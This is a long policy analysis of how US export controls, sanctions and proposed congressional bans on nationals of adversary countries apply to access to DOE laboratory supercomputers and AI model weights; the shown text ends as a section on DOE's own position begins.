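### What export law controls

The State Department controls arms exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most questions about supercomputers fall under the EAR, which apply to hardware, software and technology. "Technology" here means information, such as a chip design or a confidential maintenance manual, that is needed to develop, produce or use a product.

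Hardware controls mainly concern advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces the current approach to a November 2023 rule. Exporters need a licence to send these items to any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule has little direct effect on users of Frontier because the computer is not shipped to them.

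Software is much easier to export by accident. Sending code out of the United States or making it available for download abroad counts as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This applies to both source code, which programmers write, and object code, the compiled version that a computer runs.

The EAR cover a lot of ordinary unpublished material, but often with few restrictions. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that unpublished technology is probably controlled "at the EAR99 level or higher". EAR99 is the residual category for items not on a specific control list. These items usually need no licence unless they are destined for an embargoed country, a restricted recipient or a prohibited use such as a weapons programme.

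### Deemed exports and nationality

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. If a professor in Tennessee shows controlled source code to a visiting student from India, the law treats this as an export to India. Letting the student run the compiled program is not a deemed export, because the rule does not cover object code.

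Under the EAR, the relevant country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of birthplace. A Canadian citizen who left China as an infant therefore counts as Canadian, though DOE vets him as a Chinese national. Under ITAR, which is stricter, every citizenship a person has held is relevant.

Green-card holders are not foreign persons under either set of rules. A laboratory can show controlled source code to a Chinese citizen with a green card without a deemed-export licence, even though DOE vets her as a Chinese national.

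| Person working in the United States | DOE's access order | Deemed export under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen born in China | Country of risk | To Canada |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Country of risk | None |
| Chinese citizen, now a permanent resident of Germany | Country of risk | To Germany |
| German citizen employed by a Beijing university | Country of risk | To Germany |

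DOE's definition is broader in every row. DOE decides whether to trust a person with access to a laboratory, while a deemed-export licence concerns the release of one particular item. A German citizen with no Chinese connections passes DOE's vetting with a CV but could still need a licence to see certain source code.

The deemed-export rule applies only within the United States. Sending code to a user abroad is an ordinary export to the country she is in. A green-card holder who downloads controlled source code while visiting family in Shanghai has exported it to China.

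### Running a job and receiving the machine's technology

Using a supercomputer does not usually teach someone how to build one, and BIS has long treated the two differently. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, the bureau concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. Wiley recounts that BIS took a similar position on software that a company hosts on an American server. Foreigners' remote use of the software was not an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

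On this reasoning, a researcher in Beijing can run a simulation on Perlmutter without the machine being exported to her, however powerful it is. But if a NERSC employee emails her the manufacturer's confidential documents on how the processors communicate, that is an export to China, because the documents are "technology" in the legal sense.

Berkeley Lab warns that NERSC's systems contain "proprietary Cray development and use technology" that foreign nationals cannot access without an export licence. Perlmutter is based on Cray's designs. Taken literally, the warning is broader than the law, which exempts green-card holders and requires licences for other foreign nationals only in some cases, depending on their country and how the EAR classify the technology. The warning is still an adequate precaution for staff who handle a vendor's confidential material.

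Most users will never need that material, because they can write and run programs with public documentation. The concern is with those who work closer to the hardware, such as a foreign postdoc who helps staff tune the network, or a team that tests its software on a new machine before the vendor has published the manuals. Doudna will come from Dell, so the warning about Cray will eventually be out of date, but the warning that replaces it will raise the same problem.

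NERSC's 2007 form allowed most foreign nationals access, but provided for individual review if that access would involve releasing American software or technology.

### The fundamental-research exclusion

The results of open science mostly fall outside the EAR. The legal definition of fundamental research, as quoted by Berkeley Lab, covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The EAR does not control technology or software that arises from such research if the researchers intend to publish it. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore discuss her group's unpublished Frontier results in a team meeting without a licence.

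The exclusion covers the results of research, not the inputs. If a group used controlled source code to get its results, the code remains controlled even after the group publishes its paper. BIS told the University of California that projects also need a review for export-controlled inputs.

Berkeley Lab's export guidance gives examples of information that does not qualify:

- material received under a non-disclosure agreement
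- government information marked for official use only
- results that a sponsor or DOE must approve before publication
- equipment manuals that the vendor considers proprietary
- scientific software that is not publicly available

A company that buys private time on Lux and keeps its results secret is not doing fundamental research. Its foreign employees may need export licences for work that would need none if an academic group did it on the same machine for publication.

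Research can qualify for the exclusion even though DOE's vetting restricts who can take part. Under the regulation's note on government-funded research, results qualify if the researchers have satisfied all the government's security controls and are free to publish. DOE has long relied on this argument, and BIS confirmed it when the university asked. Project leaders who let an unvetted colleague take part have not satisfied the controls and may weaken their claim to the exclusion.

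NERSC's publication terms should not count as a security control under the regulation. Users and the laboratory send each other papers for review and comment 14 days before publication. The regulation treats prepublication review as a security control when the government can withhold permission to publish, and the user agreement gives the government no such right.

The University of California has another objection to DOE's controls. Its guidance, written for an earlier version of the access order, advises campuses in most cases to decline or terminate a DOE award if the department refuses to let a foreign national participate. The guidance covers research awards rather than computer accounts, but the university also operates Berkeley Lab, where a ban by nationality would conflict with its principles on who may take part in research.

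### Sanctions

Sanctions apply separately from export licensing, even to work intended for publication. The Treasury Department administers most sanctions programmes, which can prohibit services as well as shipments of goods. A centre that provides computer time to a sanctioned person can therefore still violate sanctions, even though BIS does not consider remote computing an export.

Some Treasury sanctions programmes restrict almost all dealings with a country, such as Iran or North Korea, while others name individuals and organisations. For Iran, residence usually matters more than citizenship. Living in Germany would therefore help an Iranian student under the Treasury's rules, but not under Oak Ridge's.

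The Commerce Department keeps its own Entity List of organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. In 2020 it added Harbin Institute of Technology, a large Chinese engineering university. NERSC's phrase "affiliates of restricted organizations" presumably covers people at organisations on lists of this kind. The phrase is not limited by nationality, so an Italian professor employed at Harbin could have as much difficulty getting access as a Chinese colleague.

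### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed its long-standing position on remote computing in November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to entities headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to entities whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will review applications case by case.

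The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media feeds.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", either at one site or across linked data centres. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Frontier's older AMD chips score about 6,100 each at their published peak speed. About 490 of Frontier's 9,400 nodes would reach the threshold, and scientists use Frontier because it can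 run jobs larger than that.

However, the rule probably does not apply to Frontier. It covers exports of chips, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a delivery from an American supplier to Tennessee is none of these. One passage in the rule refers to data centres "wherever located", which could suggest a wider scope. But the summary describes overseas data centres and does not mention government research facilities, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives the aim as preventing evasion through "data centers in third countries".

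The rule also classifies customers by where they are headquartered rather than by personal nationality, so it does not cover a Chinese citizen employed by Ohio State University. Whether it covers a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing is less clear, because the summary refers to "companies" while the more detailed explanation uses the broader word "entity". A data centre in Malaysia might well need an American licence to rent Tsinghua the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The rule would probably not apply if a Tsinghua professor won the same computing power on Frontier, where the main obstacles would be competition for time and DOE's vetting.

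Congress may go further and extend export controls to remote access itself. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to do this, and the House has passed it, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Such a law could make the machine's location much less important. Its effect on the computing centres would depend on how Congress defined remote access and whether BIS exempted open research.

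### Model weights

No export-control category now applies specifically to AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created one in January 2025, under the Biden administration. The category covered closed-weight models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a licensing requirement applied worldwide to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

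BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it, including 4E091, the category for model weights.

The control would have affected few projects at these centres even if it had survived. Frontier would need about 100 days, using the whole machine, to perform 10^26 operations at the 11.4 exaflops it achieved on the mixed-precision test. That is some 23 million node-hours, more than a quarter of what Frontier can supply in a year. A real training run would take longer because it is less efficient than the test.

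Other controls can still apply to weights. Sanctions restrict who may receive them, and the EAR restrict exports for uses such as weapons of mass destruction. Models trained on controlled technical data are harder to assess, because someone might be able to extract the data from them. A cautious export officer would probably treat their weights as controlled until the team showed otherwise.

### A materials-science project under review

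Suppose a chemist in Ohio wants to train a model that predicts the strength of new alloys. She will produce the training data with a proprietary simulation code. Her co-investigator, an Australian citizen born in China, works at a university in Brisbane. They plan to publish their findings.

The code affects which centre the chemist should choose. If it is a licensed commercial package that she runs unmodified, NERSC will treat it as third-party software, and the government gains no rights in it. If she has modified the package, or if the code belongs to an industrial partner that does not sell it, that exemption does not apply. The government could then claim unlimited rights in code that she does not own. In that case, she would do better to apply to Oak Ridge, declare the code as proprietary and check which subcontractors might see it.

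Proprietary code is not necessarily export-controlled, so she also has to ask the vendor how the code is classified under the EAR. A general-purpose materials code may well be EAR99, and she could then normally send a copy to Brisbane without a licence if the vendor's terms allow it. If the classification is stricter, she needs written approval to use the code at NERSC, and at Oak Ridge she has to follow the Export Control Group's instructions.

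Oak Ridge's reviewers will also consider the project's subject. Similar calculations can help design a bicycle frame or a missile casing, so a proposal that describes its goal only as "stronger alloys" is likely to prompt questions. The chemist can save time by naming the alloys, their intended uses and the source of any experimental data.

The co-investigator was born in China, so he must go through DOE's stricter vetting, for which the team should allow about two months. Under the EAR he counts as Australian, so sending him a copy of the code is an export to Australia. He can run the compiled program on the supercomputer through his account without receiving an export of it, as long as he cannot download it. If a Chinese student in his group wants to run jobs, she needs her own account. If he shows her controlled source code in Brisbane, this could count as a re-export to China and need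 a separate licence.

**The trained model** is easiest to share if the team intends to publish its weights. The fundamental-research exclusion then covers the weights even before publication, so the co-investigator can keep a copy in Brisbane. If the team plans to publish only a paper and keep the weights for a start-up company, the exclusion may not cover them. Without category 4E091, the weights might still need no licence for Australia, but someone would have to check. NERSC would be a poor choice for the start-up plan because its agreement forbids users to mark data they develop there as proprietary.

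Suppose the team is at Oak Ridge, and six months into the project a jet-engine manufacturer offers it test data under a non-disclosure agreement. The data would improve the model, but they are outside the fundamental-research exclusion and may be export-controlled. The chemist has to report the change of scope to OLCF so that the laboratory can reassess the project. She should keep the data off Frontier until it has, and should not send them to Brisbane until an export officer has confirmed that she can.

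## The case for barring nationals of adversary countries

In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to stop giving Chinese nationals access to any DOE laboratory "site, information, or technology" (*Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). This would end Chinese nationals' accounts on Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter as well as their visits. Senator Tom Cotton, whose office released the letter, chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. Another signer, Mike Lee of Utah, chairs the Energy Committee, which oversees the laboratories.

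Cotton and Lee wrote to Wright again in June, and Senator Mike Lee's office reproduced the letter in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). They have also sponsored the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which would bar nationals of five countries.

### The senators' argument

The senators' January letter begins with the Genesis Mission, which they believe the United States needs to beat China in AI. They also believe that China has become a serious rival only by stealing American technology. They don't think better vetting would protect the programme. In their view, DOE's intelligence office can't keep up with the number of Chinese applicants (the department approved about 3,200 in fiscal 2024, not counting green card holders). They say China also hides researchers' links to the Communist Party, so a search will probably miss them, and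 that the Chinese state can pressure researchers who have no such links.

In June, Lee and Cotton also claimed that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to help the country's intelligence services on demand. They asked how DOE would reduce remote access, citing the department's own finding that thousands of remote users work with limited oversight. They also asked whether DOE would cap Chinese participation in unclassified research, a milder measure than the ban they had requested in January.

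The reasoning in the two letters comes to this:

1. Research at the laboratories, especially for the Genesis Mission, would help China if China obtained it. (Factual, though partly a forecast.)
2. The Chinese government tries to obtain American technology, including by theft. (Factual.)
3. It can make Chinese citizens hand over what they learn at a laboratory. (Factual.)
4. DOE has too few people to vet all the Chinese nationals who apply. (Factual.)
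5. Even with enough staff, vetting would miss many ties to the Communist Party. (Factual.)
6. The risk that remains after vetting is greater than the benefit of admitting these researchers. (A judgement, which depends on facts about both.)

Therefore DOE should refuse all Chinese nationals, whatever their individual records.

The senators never argue for the judgement about benefits. Neither letter mentions anything the United States gains from Chinese researchers, so a reader who thinks the gain is large could accept all their factual claims and still reject the ban.

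The shortage of vetting staff is a weak reason for a ban, because Congress could pay for more staff. Since December 2025, Chinese nationals have also had to wait for a completed indices check before getting access, so understaffing should cause delays rather than let unchecked users in, unless officers rush the checks. Berkeley Lab's reviews, which take almost 60 days, suggest that there are delays.

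The Genesis Mission is a good reason to protect the programme itself, but the senators use it to justify closing everything the laboratories do, including unrelated work such as a simulation of exploding stars.

Supporters made a better argument at a February 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). Paul Dabbar, DOE's under secretary for science in the first Trump administration, proposed reversing the default. At present a laboratory can approve a Chinese researcher unless someone finds a problem. Dabbar would start from a ban and have senior officials grant exceptions. His proposal assumes that a laboratory should have to justify admitting a Chinese researcher, not that most Chinese scientists are spies.

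Dabbar complained that DOE had delegated approvals too far down, and had heard that a Chinese employee of a laboratory might be able to recommend or approve visitors from China. The current access order prohibits such approvals, though laboratory staff can still approve most Chinese users. Dabbar also suggested a measure short of a ban: giving under secretaries sole authority over approvals for people from countries of risk, with no power to delegate it.

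Cotton argued at the same hearing that the United States gets nothing comparable in return, because American scientists have almost no access to equivalent Chinese and Russian laboratories. This complaint about fairness would stand even if no visitor had ever stolen anything. It would also support bargaining with Beijing for access to Chinese machines, which neither letter proposes. Cotton also distrusted laboratory directors as judges of the risk, because they come from science rather than intelligence work.

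### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they know about it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask citizens for that help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law also requires the agencies to respect citizens' rights, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a scientist who thought a request unlawful would have little chance of challenging it successfully.

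The phrase "regardless of where they reside" is Lee and Cotton's interpretation of Article 7, which neither mentions nor exempts citizens abroad. Their reading is plausible given that silence and the fact that Article 10 allows the agencies to operate outside China.

The law's exact wording probably matters less than the senators suggest, because even without the law, Chinese police could put pressure on a researcher by visiting their parents. At the hearing, Dabbar cited a different statute, the National Security Law, which imposes a similar duty to assist. Senator Jim Risch of Idaho cited no statute. He said that the Chinese Communist Party debriefs students when they go home and treats whatever they know as its own. Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed with Lee that the pressure on Chinese nationals at the laboratories could be immense, and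 pointed to China's extralegal conduct towards scientists and on campuses.

The risk of compulsion is nonetheless the senators' best reason for preferring a ban to better vetting. More staff would relieve the backlog, and better intelligence might uncover hidden ties, but a records search cannot reveal a demand that nobody has made yet. A Chinese postdoc could fill in all twelve fields of DOE's questionnaire truthfully and get a call from an intelligence officer six months later.

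The senators go further in their January letter. In one paragraph they write that researchers "can be compelled" to turn over what they learned. In the next they refer to Chinese nationals "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). They offer no evidence for changing "can" to "will", although the size of the risk depends on that difference.

That risk also varies from person to person, and a reviewer can see some of the differences. Suppose one Chinese applicant has a government scholarship that requires her to return home, and parents who work for a ministry. Another has lived in Toronto for ten years with his whole family. Article 7 applies equally to both, but the Chinese government has much more leverage over the first. DOE's questionnaire already covers such ties. The answers can't rule out coercion, but they help reviewers estimate how likely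 it is and how well it might work.

A ban based on citizenship would also miss some people whom a foreign government could pressure. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai has no legal duty to help Chinese intelligence, but he may have grandparents there whom the authorities could threaten. DOE's stricter review does cover him.

The argument from compulsion shows that individual review can never eliminate the risk, but supporters of a ban must also judge that the risk is too high for every Chinese citizen and every project. That judgement depends on what a user could hand over. The argument also concerns only China, so supporters would need a separate case for excluding Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban researchers, whom the GATE Act would also bar.

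### The GATE Act

Cotton introduced the Senate bill with four other Republicans, including Lee and Susan Collins of Maine. According to PolicySoup's *GATE Act of 2025*, it went to the Energy Committee on 11 March 2025 as S. 929. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House in August 2026. The operative clauses of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026) match those of the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025).

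The ban applies to all 17 national laboratories and covers nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It exempts US citizens and green-card holders. Cotton said at the hearing that he was not talking about people who had become citizens or permanent residents. The exemption makes political sense but fits badly with his letters. A Chinese citizen with a green card has the same duty under the National Intelligence Law as one on a student visa, and the January letter lists the unknown number of green-card holders at the laboratories as an additional worry. The exemption is easier to defend on the ground that permanent residents have settled in the United States and Beijing has less hold over them, but individual review tries to assess that same leverage.

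The bill doesn't adopt DOE's broad definition of a national, which includes people born in a country or employed there. On an ordinary reading it covers only citizens. This produces some odd results for the four applicants described earlier:

| Applicant | Under the GATE Act |
|---|---|
| German in Munich | Not covered, even if she takes a job at a university in Shanghai |
| Canadian citizen born in China | Not covered, provided he is no longer a Chinese citizen |
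| Chinese citizen with a green card | Exempt |
| Iranian doctoral student in Germany | Barred without a waiver |

The first three would still go through the vetting that the access order requires. Those losing access would mainly be students, postdocs and professors on temporary visas in the United States, and researchers who log in from abroad. The bill has no exception for laboratory employees either. Anyone who needs a laboratory's approval for more than 30 consecutive days is an "assignee", and anyone who needs it for less time is a "visitor".

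The ban would take effect the day the bill became law. Laboratories could no longer admit any covered person, and would have to cut off those who had already obtained or applied for approval. Kredo likewise reads the bill as revoking existing clearances. The bill provides no transition period, even for finishing a job or copying files. A project would keep its node-hours, but if its leader were a Chinese professor on a work visa, the team would need a new leader before it could continue normally.

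Under the bill, only the Secretary of Energy could waive the ban, one person at a time. The Secretary would first have to consult DOE's intelligence director and a senior FBI official, then certify that the benefits to the United States outweigh the national security and economic risks. A statement in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Introduces GATE Act to Protect U.S. National Laboratories* (2026), from Harrigan's office, suggests that counterintelligence professionals would decide whether access serves the national interest, but they would only advise the Secretary, who could overrule them.

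The Secretary must notify six congressional committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, giving the person's country of origin, the dates of the request and the decision, and the specific reasons. The existing law for the weapons laboratories requires 30 days' advance notice instead. The GATE Act's test is also more flexible, because it weighs benefits against risks. But if DOE sought waivers for just one in ten of the Chinese nationals it approved in fiscal 2024, the Secretary would have to certify more than one every working day. A graduate student who needs a Perlmutter account would probably never get one.

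### Whether "admitting" someone includes a remote login

The GATE Act almost certainly covers remote accounts. Although it uses the word "admit", as the ban at the weapons laboratories does, it defines visitors and assignees as people who seek or have approval to access a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology". Someone who runs jobs on Aurora from Beijing is using the laboratory's technology, at least as DOE understands the term.

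The bill forbids laboratories to "admit" covered people. It separately requires them to "prohibit access", but only for those who had applied or obtained approval by the date of enactment. A lawyer for an excluded user could therefore argue that "admit" means physical entry alone. On that reading, a laboratory would have to close every existing account held by a Chinese user but could then open new ones. A court would be unlikely to accept that Congress intended this, particularly as the waiver clause refers to "admittance or access". Adding "or grant access to" to the first prohibition would remove the doubt.

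The definitions depend on approval from a laboratory, so the ban would not stop anyone from reading published results. It also does not clearly cover a Chinese coauthor who has no account but receives output files from an American colleague.

### Using intelligence money as leverage

House Republicans have instead threatened the laboratories' funding. The fiscal 2027 intelligence authorisation bill would withhold National Intelligence Program money from the national laboratories unless they deny entry to people from countries of concern, "such as Russia, China, and Iran", according to a summary by the House Intelligence Committee (2026). The programme funds most of the US intelligence agencies' work, including some that the laboratories do.

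A week before the committee acted, Representative Claudia Tenney of New York had proposed a similar condition in a separate bill. The bill includes a waiver, but hardly any official could honestly meet its terms. *Congresswoman Tenney Introduces No Hostile ONLOOKERS Act to Protect America's National Laboratories* (2026), from her office, states that an intelligence agency could use the waiver only after certifying that the activity carries no risk of foreign intelligence collection.

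| Proposal | Countries | Mechanism | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January letter | China | DOE policy against any access | None proposed |
| GATE Act | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba | Ban by statute | Green cards; waiver if benefits outweigh risks |
| Tenney's bill | Countries of risk, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | No intelligence funding for research or technical support at a laboratory that gives access | Waiver if there is no risk of intelligence collection |
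| House intelligence bill | Countries of concern, such as Russia, China and Iran | No National Intelligence Program money unless laboratories deny entry | None in the committee's summary |

A funding condition pressures a laboratory without directly forbidding anything. If Congress applied the condition laboratory by laboratory, each could choose between keeping its foreign users and keeping its intelligence work. Berkeley does no classified research and might lose little by keeping its users, while Oak Ridge would probably lose more. The public can't tell how much, because the laboratories' share of the intelligence budget is classified.

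Tenney's bill refers to laboratory "facilities, information, or technology", which would include a supercomputer account. The House committee's summary mentions only "entry". If the bill it summarizes uses the same term, a laboratory could argue that it may keep its remote Chinese users as long as none of them enters the site.

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no such condition, even though Cotton chairs the committee that wrote it. Its table of contents lists no section on access to the laboratories. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) instead directs Congress's auditors to examine how well the intelligence agencies support the vetting of Chinese applicants for student and research visas. It also encourages agencies to try new tools, including voice-based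 risk assessment, to clear vetting backlogs. These measures aim to improve individual review, which Cotton has dismissed in his letters as inadequate.

### Votes and objections

Supporters of a ban often cite a unanimous 2024 vote by the Senate Intelligence Committee. *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia from Accessing DOE Labs* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that in June the committee proposed to keep Chinese and Russian citizens without permanent residence out of DOE's laboratories unless they had a waiver. At the 2025 hearing, Lee said that the vote was 17 to 0 and that the Energy Committee's previous chairman (Joe Manchin of West Virginia) had then kept the provision out of the annual defence act. Congress restricted access only at the weapons laboratories.

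However, the 17 senators were voting on a whole intelligence bill, so the result is poor evidence of what they thought of one section. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the Energy Committee's senior Democrat, also sits on the Intelligence Committee, and eight months later he was plainly uneasy about further restrictions. He wanted DOE to brief senators on how it was carrying out the new screening law before they wrote another one. He also objected to holding the discussion in public because it might reveal weaknesses to foreign governments.

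Heinrich mainly argued that American science depends on immigrants. He cited Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who came from Italy and Germany and worked on the atomic bomb. Both had settled in the United States, though, so a law that exempts permanent residents might well have let them do that work. Heinrich thought the Trump administration had created a more immediate danger by dismissing 1,800 DOE employees, some with high security clearances, because people in financial trouble are easier for foreign agents to recruit.

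Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation under President Biden, accepted that the threat from China had grown, but worried that restrictions on personnel would extend to work that researchers mean to publish anyway. Puglisi argued that papers leave out a good deal, including data, practical know-how and failed experiments, and that these are often what people steal. But she did not want a general exclusion either. She told the committee that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China, and proposed a fast lane for researchers who agree to clear rules. Her testimony supports the senators' account of the pressure on Chinese scientists more than it supports their remedy.

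The GATE Act has not had a recorded committee vote. Lee's office blames Democrats on the Energy Committee for blocking it but does not explain how they could. Republicans held 11 of the committee's 20 seats at the time of the hearing, and Lee sets its agenda. AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no House cosponsors from either party, which gives little support to Kredo's prediction of broad bipartisan backing.

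The fiscal 2027 intelligence bills have advanced further. The Senate committee approved its version by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026. Heinrich and Ron Wyden of Oregon voted no over classified activities and the limits on debating them, not over the laboratories. The House committee met in private, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), and approved its version on 20 July. BillTrack50's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a voice vote, so there is no list of who supported the bill with the funding condition in it.

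### Prospects in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Supporters' best remaining chance in this Congress is the annual defence bill, into which lawmakers usually fold all or part of the intelligence bill, as CyberScoop notes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Negotiators can add the House's funding condition to the final text even if neither version contains it. The Energy Committee's chairman was an obstacle in 2024, but Lee, who holds that post until January, wants a ban. However, the Senate's intelligence bill has no matching provision, and a defence bill normally needs Democratic votes to pass the Senate.

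Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027 (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Bills not enacted by then will lapse, so Cotton and Harrigan would have to reintroduce the GATE Act. Cotton and Lee will also lose their chairmanships, and Heinrich is next in line to lead the Energy Committee. The committee looks unlikely to approve a total ban, but it might approve a narrower bill, since Democrats have voted for tighter screening and for the limits at the weapons laboratories.

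However, Wright could bar Chinese nationals from all the laboratories without an act of Congress by amending the access order, as the senators asked him to do in January. DOE issued the current order eleven weeks after their letter and kept individual review.

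## The case for open access with individual review

DOE's preference for reviewing people individually grew out of Cold War policy. In September 1985, the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which set out how agencies should protect federally funded research that might help the Soviet bloc. The argument for open access still starts with this directive.

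### Classify it or leave it open

Under the directive, an agency decides before it awards a grant or contract whether the results must be classified. If so, no one, American or foreign, may see them without a security clearance. Otherwise the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, unless a statute provides for it. The policy covers fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, defined much as it is in today's export rules.

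Suppose a team wants to use Aurora to study how battery electrodes wear out, and one member is a Chinese doctoral student. If the results would help a Chinese weapons programme, removing her wouldn't keep them from the programme's engineers, who could read the published paper. DOE should have classified the project, which would also have kept out every American without a clearance. If the results are harmless, removing her has no security benefit. On this reasoning, the government should judge the research without considering the researchers' nationality.

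The example leaves out the months before the paper appears, and the unpublished data and failed runs that Puglisi, the former counterintelligence officer, warned senators about. Defenders of individual review can accept Puglisi's point, because a laboratory can ask who the student works for and who is paying her before it gives her an account.

The Reagan administration relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. The American Physical Society took a similar view in 2019, according to Physics World's *US scientific societies warn security policies pose a danger to science*. The society found the government's anecdotal evidence of espionage compelling,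 but the cases it listed had affected industry, classified research and applied research, not fundamental research.

The Corson finding supports open access less strongly today because it concerned the Soviet Union, which had few scientists in American laboratories. DOE now approves thousands of Chinese nationals a year. The administration also warned in the directive that a more serious problem might develop as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

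Universities have read the directive broadly. COGR (2001), an association of research universities, told its members that the directive ruled out restrictions on publication, participation and access. The text mentions neither participation nor access, though a ban on restricting the "conduct" of research could reasonably cover the choice of colleagues. The Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a memo in which the Defense Department reaffirmed the policy for the fundamental research it funds.

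Even on the broad reading, the directive would not stop Congress from closing the laboratories to Chinese citizens through the GATE Act, because it is a presidential policy with an exception for statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed to a loophole in the directive soon after Reagan signed it. The directive is a better objection to the ban the senators asked for in January 2026, which Wright would impose without a new law. Wright would have to find an existing statute that supports the ban, or the president would have to change the policy.

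### From secrecy to disclosure

The main change came in January 2021, in the last week of President Trump's first term, when the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (NSPM-33). The memorandum cites the 1985 definition of fundamental research and credits openness for much of America's scientific lead. But Trump also directed agencies to examine unclassified research, particularly researchers' obligations to other governments.

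Lead researchers who seek federal money must disclose their jobs, other funding, foreign appointments and any part in a foreign talent programme. Peer reviewers must disclose all of these except their funding. The definition of a talent programme covers recruits of any citizenship, so an American professor with an undeclared contract at a Chinese university is as much a concern as a Chinese postdoc with one, but a nationality ban would not cover the professor.

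NSPM-33 also applies to the computing centres. Its definition of government-supported research includes projects that use government equipment or facilities, regardless of who funds the projects. The Melbourne team that ran its molecular simulation on Frontier would therefore be covered even without an American grant. Agencies must "control and track access to and utilization of" their research facilities and vet foreign visitors, but Trump did not tell them to exclude anyone by nationality.

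DOE has vetted foreign nationals since at least 2004, when it issued the first version of its access order. Throughout that time, the government has treated results as open while checking some of the people who produce them. Opponents of a ban sometimes cite Directive 189 as if it were the whole policy, omitting the vetting, which already depends on nationality.

The Biden administration kept NSPM-33 and wrote the guidance to implement it. In the White House's *Guidance for U.S. Scientific Research Security That Preserves International Collaboration* (2022), the president's science adviser accepted that China was working hard to acquire American technology illicitly. But he warned that policies that drove away foreign talent or fuelled xenophobia against Asian Americans would do more damage than any competitor could. The Association of American Universities' *Valuing Both Open Scientific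 Inquiry and National Security* called the guidance encouraging.

### What DOE defends

DOE does not appear to have answered the senators' letters publicly. Its position is clearest in two officials' testimony to House committees. *Testimony of Jay Tilden (2025)*, by the department's director of intelligence and counterintelligence, dates from December 2025, a month before the first letter. *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison (2026)*, by the chief of staff to the under secretary for science, dates from July 2026, the month after Lee and Cotton's second letter.

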